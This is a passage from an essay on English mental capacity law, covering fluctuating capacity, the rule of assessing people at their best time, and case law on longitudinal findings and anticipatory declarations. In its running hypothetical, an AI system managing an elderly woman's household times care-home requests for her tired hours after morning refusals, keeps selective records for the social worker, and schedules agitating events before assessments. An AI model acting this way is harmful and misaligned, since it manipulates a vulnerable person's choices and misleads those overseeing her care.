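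On balance, the evidence does not support the general claim that a day of ordinary decisions makes people decide badly. Parole rulings may depend somewhat on their place in the queue, though nobody has settled why. All these studies concern professionals making familiar decisions about other people, and the Swedish nurses also had software to guide them through each call. An elderly woman deciding at the end of a long day whether to give up her home has no such routine or software to rely on, and none of the studies tested anyone in her position.

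### Alcohol and drugs

Intoxication can count as a temporary impairment under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A very drunk patient in an emergency department may forget an explanation before the doctor has finished giving it. Less drunk patients are harder to judge, and a blood alcohol reading is of limited help. Regular heavy drinkers can function at levels that would leave other people barely conscious, and the same person is usually more impaired while the level is rising than at the same level while it is falling. A head injury or low blood sugar can also look like drunkenness.

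For these reasons, the American College of Emergency Physicians advised in 2006 that doctors should use a patient's cognitive abilities, rather than a particular blood alcohol level, to decide when to begin a psychiatric assessment. The same reasoning applies to consent, because a blood alcohol reading doesn't measure whether a patient can explain what might happen if he goes home with an untreated head wound. A doctor who relied on the reading could override a refusal from a patient who understands the risk, or accept agreement from one who has a low reading but is badly confused.

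Alcohol can also sway the decisions of someone who still has capacity. *Alcohol Myopia* (Steele and Josephs, 1990) argued that drunk people respond mainly to whatever is most immediate and obvious, and give less thought to anything remote. If this is right, alcohol can make people more likely to refuse some things as well as to agree to others. A drunk man might accept an offer that promises comfort now but leaves him worse off next month, or turn down a sensible operation because he is thinking more about the needle than the later benefit.

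Sedatives and strong painkillers can disturb judgement, but so can the pain they relieve. A patient may be in too much pain to concentrate before a dose and too drowsy soon after it. The best time to talk to her may be a fairly short period after the drowsiness fades and before the pain returns. Whoever schedules both the medicine and the conversation can easily place the conversation inside or outside that period.

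### Pain and labour

Pain and strong emotion can change what people want as well as how clearly they think. In *Hot-Cold Empathy Gaps and Medical Decision Making*, Loewenstein (2005) described how people in a calm or "cold" state underestimate how much pain, fear or craving would change their preferences. He also described how people already in such a "hot" state underestimate how much it affects what they want, and so expect to still want the same thing after it passes.

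Labour offers an unusual chance to observe how pain affects decisions, because women can state their preferences before, during and after it. In *Discount functions and the measurement of patients' values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) studied a small group of women deciding about anaesthesia. Before labour and in its early stages, they generally preferred to avoid it. During active labour their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia.

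The change in the women's answers doesn't settle which answer deserves more respect. Pain could have distorted their judgement, but they could equally have found out only during labour how bad the pain was, which would make their earlier preference the uninformed one. It seems reasonable to look at how long the consequences last. Anaesthesia mostly affects the hours in which the woman is in pain, so her wishes during those hours should count for a great deal. If someone asked her in the same hours to agree to sterilisation, she would live with the result long after the pain had gone, so the wishes she has when she is not in pain would matter more. Some laws restrict asking women to consent to sterilisation during labour.

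A move to a care home is also a decision whose effects outlast the state the person was in when they made it. Suppose a woman's hip hurts badly one evening and she says she can't go on living alone. Because of the pain, she may have realised something true about her situation, particularly if it comes back every night. But if a change of medicine would stop it, she would be giving up her home over a problem that may be gone in a week.

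### The will to live in dying patients

Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, tested whether the wish to go on living changes within a day. Twice a day, 168 cancer patients in palliative care marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line, along with their pain, anxiety, breathlessness and other symptoms.

The median change between ratings was under 10 millimetres, both over 12 hours and over 30 days. But the largest change each patient showed averaged about 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 over 30 days. A doctor who asked a patient at two random times would therefore usually get much the same answer, but someone who could watch her continuously and choose when to ask might get a very different one.

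The largest changes probably exaggerate how much people's underlying wishes changed. Some of the difference between any two marks on a line is noise, and the largest difference tends to grow with the number of marks a patient makes. Only patients who were mentally and physically fit enough took part, well under a third of those admitted, so the results may not hold for sicker people. Rating one's will to live is also different from making a decision, and a patient who gives a low rating one morning has not refused treatment by doing so.

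Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and the patient's general sense of well-being were the main predictors of the will to live, and their relative importance changed as death approached. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* also links a weaker will to live with severe suffering and uncontrolled symptoms. In *To Live or Die*, half of the people aged 100 or more who did not want to live longer were in pain often or always, compared with 23 per cent of those who did. This comparison cannot show that pain weakened anyone's will to live, because poor health could have caused both the pain and the weaker will to live. Still, doctors can often treat pain, anxiety and breathlessness. When a patient asks to stop treatment while any of these is severe, there is reason to treat the symptom and ask her again, if her condition allows the time.

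### Impairment below the legal threshold

A capacity assessment does not cover whether a person would have chosen differently after a night's sleep, so assessing someone when a request is made would often fail to reveal that the request was timed for when they were tired.

English law has another way to deal with pressure on a capable person. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman who was seriously ill after a road accident spent time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, and then refused a blood transfusion. The Court of Appeal held that doctors had been entitled to give her blood. Lord Donaldson explained that a patient who is very tired, in pain or depressed is much less able to resist having her will overborne. A court can therefore take her condition into account even if it did not remove her capacity, but it must still decide whether someone else's influence displaced her own decision.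 A polite and accurate question at five in the afternoon involves no obvious pressure, so it would probably not meet that test.

Tiredness also doesn't always favour the person who is asking. The students in the confession experiment could end the matter by signing, whereas the supposedly tired judges could end it by refusing. If tired people do tend to choose the easiest option, their answer will depend on which option is easiest. A tired woman might reject a care home because staying put requires nothing of her, or agree to it because the system has already filled in the forms and will raise the subject again tomorrow if she refuses. The wording of the request and the effort each answer requires can therefore matter as much as the time of day.

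An observer could tell that the system had timed its five o'clock request only if they knew that the woman had refused on several mornings and that the system no longer raised the subject before lunch.

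## The rule that people should be assessed at their best

The woman in the hypothetical case is clearest in the morning, so anyone who wants her own decision about the care home should talk to her then. Under guidance for doctors and social workers, the same applies to everyone they assess. They should assess people, and ask them for decisions, when those people are most able to decide. This best-time rule is the main protection against an assessment at half past six, but it protects her less well against someone who knows her pattern and wants a particular answer.

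### Where the rule comes from

The rule follows from two duties in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, although the Act doesn't mention the time of day and, as Landmark Chambers' *Fluctuating capacity* points out, doesn't expressly deal with fluctuating capacity. One duty, under section 1(3), is to take all practicable steps to help a person decide. If the woman is usually clear at ten, an assessor who sees her only at half past six has missed an easy step.

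Section 4(3) applies once someone has found that she lacks capacity. Whoever then decides in her best interests must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity for the matter and, if so, when. She is likely to regain it tomorrow morning. The section doesn't strictly require anyone to wait, but a person who moved her that evening would have trouble explaining the hurry.

The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2007) recommends assessing people when they are "in the best state to make the decision, if possible". Staff should look for the time of day when the person is most alert, which for some people is the afternoon or early evening. They may need to try several times. Under guideline NG108 from NICE, which produces official guidance for health and social care in England, assessors should know the person well enough to recognise the best time, except in an emergency or when the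 person is new to services. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences has firmer guidelines, under which doctors must choose a time and setting in which the patient feels comfortable and is in the best possible state.

### How a practitioner applies it

A social worker assessing whether the woman can decide about the care home should first ask whether the decision can wait. A vacancy at the home or a planned discharge from hospital can feel like a deadline without being one, and the Code advises staff to challenge unnecessary time limits. If the woman is recovering from depression, or new tablets are making her drowsy, the social worker should wait for her to improve where that is practical and appropriate.

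The social worker then needs to learn the woman's pattern. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* recommends asking the family when and where a patient is at her best, and whether she gets confused later in the day. Care workers and day centre staff may also know. It is better to ask for particular occasions and dates, because general impressions can be unreliable, as the carers' unsteady ratings in Elder and colleagues' study showed. The social worker will probably also rely on the AI system's records, and if the system's account is selective, she could easily choose a bad hour for the assessment.

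The place of an assessment matters too, because people are usually more at ease at home than in a doctor's surgery, and a private room with the television off makes it easier to concentrate. The Code gives the example of Luke, a young man with a brain injury who needs an operation on his leg. A surgeon explains the operation on the early morning ward round and asks him to sign a consent form, but he gets angry and won't discuss it. His nurse knows that he is more alert later in the day and responds better to one person than to a group. After lunch she takes him to a private room and repeats the information, and this time he understands it well enough to decide.

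Staff should treat whatever is making a person worse before assessing her. When a patient with dementia also has delirium, the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences requires doctors to treat the underlying medical problem first. They should also check her medicines, food, drink and pain relief. For someone in severe distress after a bereavement, the Code suggests it may be possible to delay the decision until after psychological therapy.

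The Code doesn't follow its own advice in every example. In one, Mr Elliott, who is 87, has capacity to decide to stay at home despite his daughter's worries. Two months later he breaks his leg and becomes confused and depressed in hospital, where he asks to go home. The staff doubt his capacity and refer him to a specialist in old age psychiatry. Nobody considers treating the confusion and asking him again a week or two later, although waiting might help in a case like this.

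At the assessment, the social worker should deal with one decision at a time, in short sentences, and make sure the woman has her glasses and hearing aid if she wants them. NICE adds that supporting someone to decide does not involve persuading her. After a few minutes, the social worker should check whether the woman can roughly explain what she has heard. Answers to yes-or-no questions are poor evidence of understanding, because a polite person can give them without having followed anything. Asking the important questions again in different words will show whether her answers are consistent.

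NICE also expects the assessor to record the practicable steps she took and to set a date for reviewing the result. It doesn't list the time of day separately, but choosing a good time is one of those steps, so she should also record when she did the assessment and why she chose that time. A social worker who booked an appointment for half past six would have to write down her reason, and might realise that she didn't have one. If the woman fails the assessment even at a good time, Wilkinson recommends noting that she may regain capacity and need another assessment.

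### When the decision cannot wait

When a person lacks capacity and any delay would harm her, others have to act, but they should do only what is necessary until she can decide for herself. In the House of Lords case *Re F* (1990), Lord Goff said that a surgeon operating on someone knocked unconscious in an accident should do "no more than is reasonably required" before the patient wakes, because the patient can then take part in decisions about longer-term treatment.

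In the Canadian case *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean section found fibroid tumours in the wall of the woman's womb and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the risks of another pregnancy. The court held him liable. Another pregnancy might have been dangerous, but the danger wasn't immediate, and he could have asked her when she woke up.

The 2005 Act leads to much the same result. Anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity must look for a way that restricts her rights and freedom less. Under the Code, this includes considering whether to act at all. In Switzerland, emergency teams give priority to saving life, limiting lasting damage and relieving symptoms. They should review the first treatment decision once the patient is stable and relatively free of symptoms.

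If the woman in the hypothetical case falls at half past six and may have broken her hip, somebody should take her to hospital, relieve her pain and arrange an X-ray. If she can't safely be alone that night, a carer could stay with her, or she could spend a few nights in a care home. None of this requires anyone to end her tenancy or sell her furniture. A useful test of any urgent step is whether she could still decide the next morning where to live.

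But temporary arrangements can become permanent. A woman who spends three weeks in a care home may lose strength and confidence, and her family may get used to the relief from caring for her. Some decisions also can't be made smaller. Surgery to remove a burst appendix can't be done in part, and a patient with psychosis may need a full course of treatment before she can make decisions about treatment.

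Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England, advises its staff to assess a person more than once if a decision cannot wait for capacity to return. This takes at least a few hours, so it suits a planned discharge better than an emergency such as a haemorrhage. If staff expect a crisis, they can also ask the person in advance what they would want. NICE recommends offering advance care planning to people whose capacity fluctuates as well as to those likely to lose it.

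### An outdated Code

Parliament approved the Code, and anyone acting in a professional capacity must have regard to it, but no government has updated it since 2007. *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen, 2025) lists the passages most obviously out of date and advises professionals to depart from the Code where court decisions have superseded it. For example, the Code tells assessors to look for an impairment of the mind or brain before asking whether the person can make the decision, but the Supreme Court reversed that order in 2021.

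The advice on choosing a good time still stands, but Ruck Keene and colleagues criticise the Code's paragraphs on fluctuating capacity for confusing a temporary inability to decide, which the right help will resolve, with capacity that comes and goes whatever anyone does. The Code also gives little help with decisions that a person has to make repeatedly. *Assessing capacity in cases of fluctuating decision making ability* reports that the Court of Protection has taken a different approach to these decisions.

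In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS* (2025), Mr Justice Cobb also limited what counts as support. He held that a decision lacks the self-determination that capacity involves if the person can make it capably only while living under continuous and effectively compulsory protections and restrictions. Moving a conversation from the evening to the morning is well within this limit, but the ruling means that an assessor can't count every arrangement that produces a sensible answer as support.

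The UK government consulted on a new draft of the Code in 2022 but never took it forward. Browne Jacobson's *Liberty Protection Safeguards 2026 consultation announced* reports that on 18 October 2025 the government promised another consultation in the first half of 2026. It was to focus mainly on the Liberty Protection Safeguards, a scheme for authorising care that deprives people of their liberty. Ministers had originally planned to introduce the scheme in 2020. The government said it would use the responses to prepare a final Code and lay it before Parliament.

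The consultation does not appear to have opened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court changed the law on deprivation of liberty. Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* (2026) reports that the care minister told a parliamentary committee that implementing the judgment was the immediate priority and that more guidance would follow in the autumn. The minister also warned practitioners against "superficial or rushed assessments". The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) confirmed that the requirements of the 2005 Act had not changed. Staff therefore still have to take all practicable steps, and the Code that explains those steps dates from 2007.

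### What assessors do in practice

Nobody seems to have measured how often assessors choose a good time. The Swiss paper *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* comes closer than most. It examines 11 difficult cases from interviews with doctors, all of whom had taken two hours of training a few months earlier. In the published case summaries, no doctor moves an assessment to a better time of day. But the interviewers were evaluating a new assessment form, so the doctors may have paid attention to timing without mentioning it.

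Some doctors did ask more than once. After an operation for a tumour, one patient with mild dementia refused chemotherapy because she would lose her hair. She forgot the risks and benefits after each appointment, so the doctor explained them again at the next one, which tested whether her refusal was stable. She gave the same answer every time, and the doctor judged her capable. In two other cases, relatives or professionals could no longer provide enough care at home, and doctors persuaded the patients, or told them repeatedly, that they needed to enter a nursing home. The purpose of repetition in these cases was to get the patient to accept the move.

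Researchers who recruit people with dementia face a similar conflict. Of the 60 who answered the survey in *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research*, 35 felt fairly confident about judging capacity to consent and only 8 felt very confident. They said they had too little time to get to know people, and some had to make the judgement by telephone or video call. One described a conflict between meeting recruitment targets and assessing capacity objectively. The paper also covers a random sample of 41 completed dementia studies. Of the 24 that included people with dementia as participants, only 13 described how consent was obtained, so there is little information in published research about when participants were asked for it.

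### A good hour and the rest of the day

Assessing someone at her best may give a misleading picture of how she manages the rest of the time. Psychologists know this problem best from people with damage to the frontal lobes, which help us plan, control impulses and act on our intentions. George and Gilbert (2018), in *Mental Capacity Act (2005) assessments*, describe a "frontal lobe paradox", in which patients talk sensibly about what they should do but can't do it in daily life. A man may explain clearly in an interview why he mustn't spend his compensation all at once, and then spend it. He does better in the interview because the interviewer keeps him on the subject and puts the choices in order, which his injury stops him from doing for himself.

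Dementia can also be hard to detect in conversation. Some of the surveyed researchers had met people who hid their difficulties very well, including "excellent conversationalists". The Code warns that good manners and language skills don't prove that a person understands information or can weigh it. For people with brain injuries, NICE recommends observing them in real life as well as holding a structured interview. Changing the time of the interview wouldn't solve this problem, since someone with frontal lobe damage may interview well at any time of day.

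For the woman in the hypothetical case, the difficulty is that her condition changes over the day. At ten in the morning she decides to go on living alone, but at nine in the evening she may leave the gas on. Someone could fairly object that she is not in the same state when she makes the decision as when she has to live with it.

A morning assessment is incomplete unless it covers her evenings, because what happens after dark is relevant to the decision. The social worker should tell her about the gas and ask what she makes of it. If she accepts that it happens and would still rather take the risk, or agrees to have the cooker switched off at six, she is weighing the right information. If she insists that it never happens, despite good evidence, she may lack capacity even at her best time of day.

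Assessing people at their best also makes a finding of incapacity more reliable. A woman who fails an assessment at six in the evening might have passed it that morning, so the result does not settle whether she lacks capacity. The finding is much stronger if she fails when rested, free of pain and properly supported.

### Lucid intervals

Courts upheld decisions made during good periods long before there was a Code. In *Cartwright v Cartwright* (1793), an English court upheld the will of a woman whose relatives and doctor had treated her as insane. Her attendants had untied her hands so that she could write, and described her pacing the room and throwing pieces of paper on the fire. But the will was orderly and sensible, and the judge took this as evidence that she had written it in a lucid interval, a period when her reason had returned.

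Shulman, Hull and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive fluctuations and the lucid interval in dementia*, doubted that this rule fits dementia. They argued that the fluctuations doctors see are usually short and mainly affect attention and alertness. Making a will depends more on memory and on complex abilities, such as comparing the claims of different relatives, and these don't briefly recover. If they are right, a patient who seems much better for a few hours may still be unable to make a will.

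This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to prove a lucid interval after the person has died, often with no assessment from the time and with witnesses who stand to inherit. It is less of a problem for the best-time rule, which only determines when the person is assessed. The woman still has to pass the assessment at ten o'clock, and she will fail it if Shulman and colleagues' argument holds for her.

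Their argument also allows that some people could pass a capacity assessment. Someone close to the threshold might cross it when she is alert, particularly if the decision is simpler than dividing an estate. The argument concerns dementia, whereas a patient whose delirium has cleared may have recovered completely.

### Choosing the good hour to get a yes

The best-time rule can serve people who want a particular answer. A son who wants his mother to give him her house has a reason to take her to the solicitor at ten in the morning, when she is most likely to pass a capacity assessment. An official may prefer a finding of capacity because it lets him leave someone in squalid conditions and call it her choice. In 2014 a House of Lords committee, quoted by Scott and Ruck Keene, reported evidence that some professionals had deliberately misused the presumption of capacity to avoid responsibility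 for vulnerable adults. The stakes may soon rise with the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) notes that the bill refers directly to the 2005 Act, and so brings in the duty to support people to decide.

In most of these cases the timing itself does no harm. At ten the mother is best able to refuse, ask what happens to her if her son sells the house, or see that he is hurrying her, so her agreement then is better evidence of what she wants than her agreement at five. The danger comes from pressure, which can work on capable people at any hour. NICE tells practitioners to watch for undue influence by the person someone has chosen to support them, and the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences insists that patients always get a chance to speak in private.

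A subtler problem is that the woman's "best" hour can be taken to mean the hour when she agrees. She may be equally clear on Tuesday and Sunday mornings but more willing to move on Sundays, after her daughter has visited and the flat feels empty. Someone who wanted her to move could honestly say that Sunday morning was a good time to assess her. To prevent this, whoever picks the hour should rely on evidence of how well she follows and explains things, and ignore which answer she tends to give.

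Staff may also apply the rule only to refusals. In the Code's example, the nurse went back to Luke after lunch because he had refused to talk about the operation in the morning. If he had signed the form that morning without understanding any of it, the surgeon might well have accepted it. The Code warns that agreement doesn't prove capacity, but people usually look for a better time because of a refusal. All three treatment decisions among the Swiss team's difficult cases were refusals.

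The Code's advice that staff may have to try several times is meant for people who have not yet managed to decide, so it does not justify continuing to ask someone who has. If the woman refuses on two mornings when she is thinking clearly, and can explain why, she has made her decision, and for the system to book a third morning would be an attempt to change it.

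## Continuing decisions and findings of incapacity that last

The woman in the hypothetical case can put off deciding about the care home until a clear morning, but many other decisions can't wait. If she has diabetes, she may need insulin at night as well as in the morning. A man selling roof repairs may ring her doorbell at seven in the evening. English judges have had to work out what should happen when a person can make such decisions only some of the time. Some of their answers involve a finding of incapacity that still applies when the person is clear-headed.

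### Why some decisions cannot wait

Making a will is a single act. If the woman is confused when her solicitor arrives, the solicitor can come back on a better day, and once she has signed the will, later confusion doesn't undo it. Sir Mark Hedley contrasted this with managing money in *A, B and C v X, Y and Z* (2012), in a passage that Mrs Justice Lieven quoted in *A Local Authority v PG & Ors* (2023). The man in the 2012 case had fluctuating capacity, and Hedley accepted that a "snapshot" would sometimes show him able to manage his affairs. But he found that the man lacked capacity to do so, because managing affairs is continuous and its demands "may be unpredictable and may occasionally be urgent".

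Continuing decisions also depend on one another. A safe dose of insulin depends on what the woman has eaten and on her last blood sugar reading, so a mistake at supper changes what is safe at bedtime. She needs only one good hour to make a will, but she could plan her spending sensibly every morning and still lose her savings in one evening phone call.

Some changes in a person's life involve both kinds of decision. Moving into a care home is a single decision, but living there means accepting or refusing help several times a day with washing, medicines and going out.

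The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* has no separate test for continuing decisions. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), Lord Stephens said in the Supreme Court that the question is whether the person can make a specific decision when it needs to be made. Courts ordinarily answer this with a general, forward-looking assessment at the date of the hearing. He called evidence of fluctuating capacity "an appropriate qualification" to that assessment, which leaves open what the qualification should be. As far as the barrister writing for Landmark Chambers knew, nobody had asked the Court of Appeal for specific guidance, so individual judges have developed the law case by case.

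### Diabetes as one decision or many

*Greenwich v CDM* concerned a woman with diabetes, other physical illnesses and a personality disorder, who sometimes refused the treatment she needed. In 2018 Mr Justice Cohen held that her capacity fluctuated and that staff had to consider each decision as it arose. He added that she had capacity when she made appropriate decisions about her diabetes and lacked it when she made "manifestly inappropriate" ones. According to Landmark Chambers, this in effect let staff override any refusal they thought manifestly inappropriate.

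That is hard to reconcile with the rule that an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. Perhaps this woman's worst decisions came from her disorder, in which case the outcome was a fair guide to her state of mind. But if capacity were generally judged by outcomes, the choice of moment would not matter, because someone who disliked a person's refusal could treat it as proof that she was unable to decide.

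The case returned to court in 2019 with new evidence. Mr Justice Newton considered whether managing diabetes was a series of "micro" decisions or one "macro" decision. He concluded that it was a "global decision", because diet, blood tests, insulin and going to hospital depend on one another. The woman lacked capacity to make it, and since her personality disorder was lifelong, this was unlikely to change.

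Lawyers disagree about what this ruling supports. Lieven saw it as close to Hedley's approach in another 2019 case, *Cheshire West v PWK*, described below. Landmark Chambers argues that Newton did not think the woman's capacity fluctuated, because her disorder overwhelmed her whenever she tried to weigh the information. On that reading, he did not decide that someone who can sometimes make a decision may count as unable to make it.

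The *Landmark Chambers* reading seems better, because the breadth of a decision is separate from how long a finding about it lasts. A woman might never be able to manage all of her diabetes, or she might be able to manage all of it until four in the afternoon. Still, breadth matters to anyone whose abilities vary. If an assessor asks about "your care" as a whole, the woman has to understand a great deal at once, but she might pass easily if asked only about who helps her wash. An AI system that drafts the referral to the social worker could influence the result through the question it proposes and the time of the appointment.

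### The longitudinal approach

Hedley developed his reasoning in *Cheshire West v PWK* (2019), a different case from the 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling, though it involved the same council. PWK might well have had capacity when he was relaxed, but many things could make him anxious, and he could then become overwhelmed and make decisions he later regretted. The decisions before the court were all ones he had to make repeatedly.

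Hedley took the longitudinal approach, judging capacity for continuing decisions over a long period instead of at one moment, and concluded that PWK lacked capacity for all of them. Hedley thought this approach was clearer because "the starting point is incapacity" and carers would not have to reassess PWK whenever his mood changed.

Anyone deciding for PWK still had to consider whether he was likely to have capacity later, and to take account of his wishes. The closer he was to having capacity when a decision was made, the more weight his views had to carry. The decision also had to remain open to change in case he regained capacity.

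Lieven followed this approach for PG, a 34-year-old woman with autism and an intellectual disability who lived in supported accommodation. Two staff supported her for 15 hours a day and one for the other nine. In the community she had run into the road, approached men she did not know and got into a man's car. Sirens, court hearings, a change of home or drinking too much could upset her.

A psychologist who had known PG for years said that she could weigh up risks when calm but struggled to when very anxious. Lieven noticed that this makes assessment difficult, because PG might well be calm and capable during an assessment but was much less likely to be so when she had to decide whether to get into a stranger's car. The psychologist could not say with confidence how often PG lacked capacity in such encounters. Sometimes her decisions were capable but unwise, and only someone who spoke to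 her at the time could tell these from decisions she lacked the capacity to make.

The parties agreed that PG could decide where to live. Lieven declared that PG lacked capacity to make decisions about her care and her contact with other people. The declaration applied even though PG sometimes made capable decisions about both. Lieven told the care workers to protect PG's autonomy as far as possible and to interfere only as much as her safety required.

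### Anticipatory declarations

The main alternative is an anticipatory declaration, a court order that says what may be done if a person later loses capacity. Mr Justice Cobb made one in *Wakefield v DN* (2019). DN was an autistic man with an anxiety disorder who usually had capacity but lost it during what everyone involved called "meltdowns". He accepted that he could not weigh information about his care at those times.

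Cobb declared that DN had capacity to decide about his home, care and treatment except during a meltdown. If staff reasonably believed that he was having one, they could follow a care plan attached to the order, which described what triggered his meltdowns. Any restrictions had to be the minimum necessary, and staff had to take reasonable steps to limit his distress and preserve his dignity. The order also protected staff from being sued for restraining him.

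Such an order works only if carers can recognise when it applies. In *Oldham v KZ* (2024), Mrs Justice Theis made one because KZ's carers could clearly tell when he became so distressed that he was likely to lose capacity.

She refused to make one in the same year, in *Leicestershire County Council v P & Anor* (2024). Blake Morgan's *Anticipatory declarations* reports that an expert described P as having complex post-traumatic stress disorder with dissociative characteristics. During dissociation, a person may feel cut off from her surroundings or her own identity. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the evidence was unclear about how carers could recognise P's dissociation, how often it happened and how long it lasted. Nobody in the case argued for the longitudinal approach.

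Theis held that courts have the power to make anticipatory declarations but should first consider whether carers can manage without one. Courts must take care not to endanger the person's freedom to make unwise decisions. They also need clear evidence about when the person will lack capacity and what the person's best interests will then require, because a judge looking at the facts on the day might reach a different conclusion.

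In P's case, carers could rely on section 5 of the Act, which generally allows them to act in her best interests if they reasonably believe that she lacks capacity. They would have to judge her state of mind at the time whether or not there was a declaration. P wanted a crisis plan that would allow staff to follow her if she left the house and to stop her from disabling the internet.

Ms Justice Henke reached a similar conclusion in *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors* (2025). AW was an 18-year-old autistic woman with complex post-traumatic stress disorder and a history of self-harm. The court's expert, a psychiatrist, saw her three times and found her able to understand and discuss the proceedings. He thought she could temporarily lose the ability to weigh information about her care, but that this happened in predictable circumstances, such as when a relationship broke down or she felt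 her autonomy was threatened. He advised in writing that a declaration could work if staff had clear, objective criteria and continuing training.

After he gave evidence in court, all the parties agreed that he had not described those circumstances clearly enough. Henke declined to make a declaration, found that AW had capacity in every area before the court, and dismissed the case. She had reminded herself to guard against the "protection imperative", the danger that wanting to keep someone safe will make professionals less objective about that person's capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipating the reasonableness of responses* places the case in a "near-continuous stream" of judgments about applying to people's lives a test that is tied to particular moments.

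### Practical rules and capable hours

Lieven preferred the longitudinal approach mainly because care workers could follow it. Under an anticipatory declaration, PG's carers would have had to judge her capacity while she was shouting at a stranger or walking into traffic. Different workers might have reached different answers, particularly if some had seen only part of the incident. Lieven thought such a declaration would fail to protect PG and would probably do little for her autonomy. She claimed only that the longitudinal approach suited the way PG's capacity changed, not that it is better in general.

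An anticipatory declaration respects a person's decisions during periods of capacity more than a lasting finding of incapacity does. Whenever DN was calm, he could make his own decisions without anyone having to show that they were in his best interests. PG's carers had to respect her views when she was calm, but under the declaration in her case those views were no longer binding.

Landmark Chambers objects that the longitudinal approach reverses the Act's presumption of capacity, since Hedley started from incapacity. A person lacks capacity under the Act only if an impairment makes her unable to decide at the material time, so someone who can decide at ten o'clock should not lose the right to make that decision because of what happens at six. Under section 5, carers also seem to be expected to consider capacity for each matter before acting. Considering the person's wishes in a best-interests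 decision doesn't solve the problem, because nobody should be making one for her while she has capacity.

The best answer to this objection is that the material time for some matters is a period. If the decision is how to manage a bank account that is open all day, someone who can manage it only until mid-afternoon is unable to manage it, and evidence of this rebuts the presumption of capacity instead of reversing it. That seems reasonable for money but less convincing for contact with other people. If a calm woman wants to see a friend on Saturday morning, carers can consider that decision separately. The objection seems right in principle for decisions like hers, even if staff would find it difficult to consider each one separately.

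An anticipatory declaration also has problems. Staff have to decide when it applies, and it doesn't help when a person with capacity makes a decision that leads them into danger, such as going alone to a place where they are likely to panic.

The workability argument also depends on how well carers can observe the person. A care worker who arrives halfway through an incident has little evidence to judge by, but a system that had monitored the person all day could perhaps detect a loss of capacity much earlier. This would make anticipatory declarations more practical, and so help to preserve the person's authority during her good hours. But the system would then in effect determine when her authority ended, and if it were slightly oversensitive, it could end her authority every afternoon while she still had capacity.

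A common working test for continuing decisions is whether the person can make them more often than not. It broadly fits the different outcomes for DN, who usually had capacity, and PG, whose loss of capacity Lieven considered a more fundamental part of her general presentation. But neither Lieven nor Hedley decided by counting how often the person had capacity. For PWK, Hedley treated the unpredictability of his anxiety, and the seriousness and breadth of its effects, as decisive. A person who nearly always decides well may still need protection if a rare lapse could lead them to step into traffic.

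The test also gives different results depending on what people count. Suppose the woman in the hypothetical case is awake from eight in the morning until ten at night and clear-headed until two in the afternoon. She can make decisions about her care for six of her 14 waking hours, which is less than half. But if eight of the 12 care decisions she faces each day arise before two, she makes two-thirds of them capably. If the system moved four of those eight decisions, including those about her bath and medicine review, to the evening, she would make only a third capably, although her capacity had not changed.

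### The circular problem of a controlled routine

Restrictions can help a person keep her capacity to make decisions. Landmark Chambers describes people who stay calm, and so can make many of their own decisions, while carers limit where they go and whom they meet. Since such a person has capacity, carers can't justify the limits by saying she lacks it. If they lift the limits, she may meet someone who upsets her and lose capacity as a result, and the carers can intervene only once she is already in danger.

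If she agrees to the restrictions, there is little difficulty. If she refuses, Landmark Chambers suggests that the High Court might use its inherent jurisdiction, a power outside the 2005 Act that can protect vulnerable adults who have capacity. But judges have said they should use it sparingly, and Lieven has suggested reserving it for "truly exceptional cases".

Cobb's ruling in *Calderdale v LS* offers another way out of the circle by treating her as lacking capacity, because a capable decision does not count if the person can make it only under continuous and effectively compulsory restrictions. The drawback is that her good decisions under the restrictions are no longer evidence that she can decide. To show that she could do so without them, she would need a chance to try, which the people who control the restrictions would have to give her.

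People who run a routine can also help to cause a loss of capacity. The psychiatrist thought AW's bad periods should be broadly avoidable or short with proper support. Concerns about one care agency included staff waking her, and she later told her solicitor that comments from care staff had badly "triggered" her eating disorder. PG's triggers included changes of home and discussions about court hearings, both of which other people arranged. An assessor who finds a person distressed should therefore ask what happened in the hours before, although none of this shows that anyone meant to make either woman lose capacity.

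A system that ran the woman's household could affect her abilities in small ways. She might stay clear-headed until supper if it kept her afternoons quiet and sent a carer she knew, but after a delivery, a new carer and a conversation about her finances, all scheduled between three and five, she might be too agitated by six to follow an explanation. Each event could have a plausible reason. Someone who checked only the time of the assessment would miss the effect of the earlier events, particularly if six had once been a good hour for her.

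### Consent without capacity

The longitudinal approach affects whether a person may decide. For people who can't, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* affects whether they receive independent checks when others confine them. The court held that such a person can still validly consent to confinement if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them.

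The UK Supreme Court also abandoned the "acid test" from *Cheshire West*, under which a person without capacity was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. It now requires decision-makers to consider the whole situation, including the type, length and effects of the restrictions and how normal the setting is. Kelly and colleagues note that the judges regarded locking a care home's doors to stop vulnerable residents from wandering into the street as a fairly limited restriction.

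The ruling does not directly address someone whose wishes change from hour to hour. The closest example is MEG, one of the three people in the *Cheshire West* case, who lived in a small residential home. She had outbursts, staff sometimes restrained her, and she took tranquillisers. The Supreme Court nevertheless thought she was happy enough there to have given valid consent. The judges seem to have considered her general attitude over time rather than treating each outburst as a withdrawal of consent.

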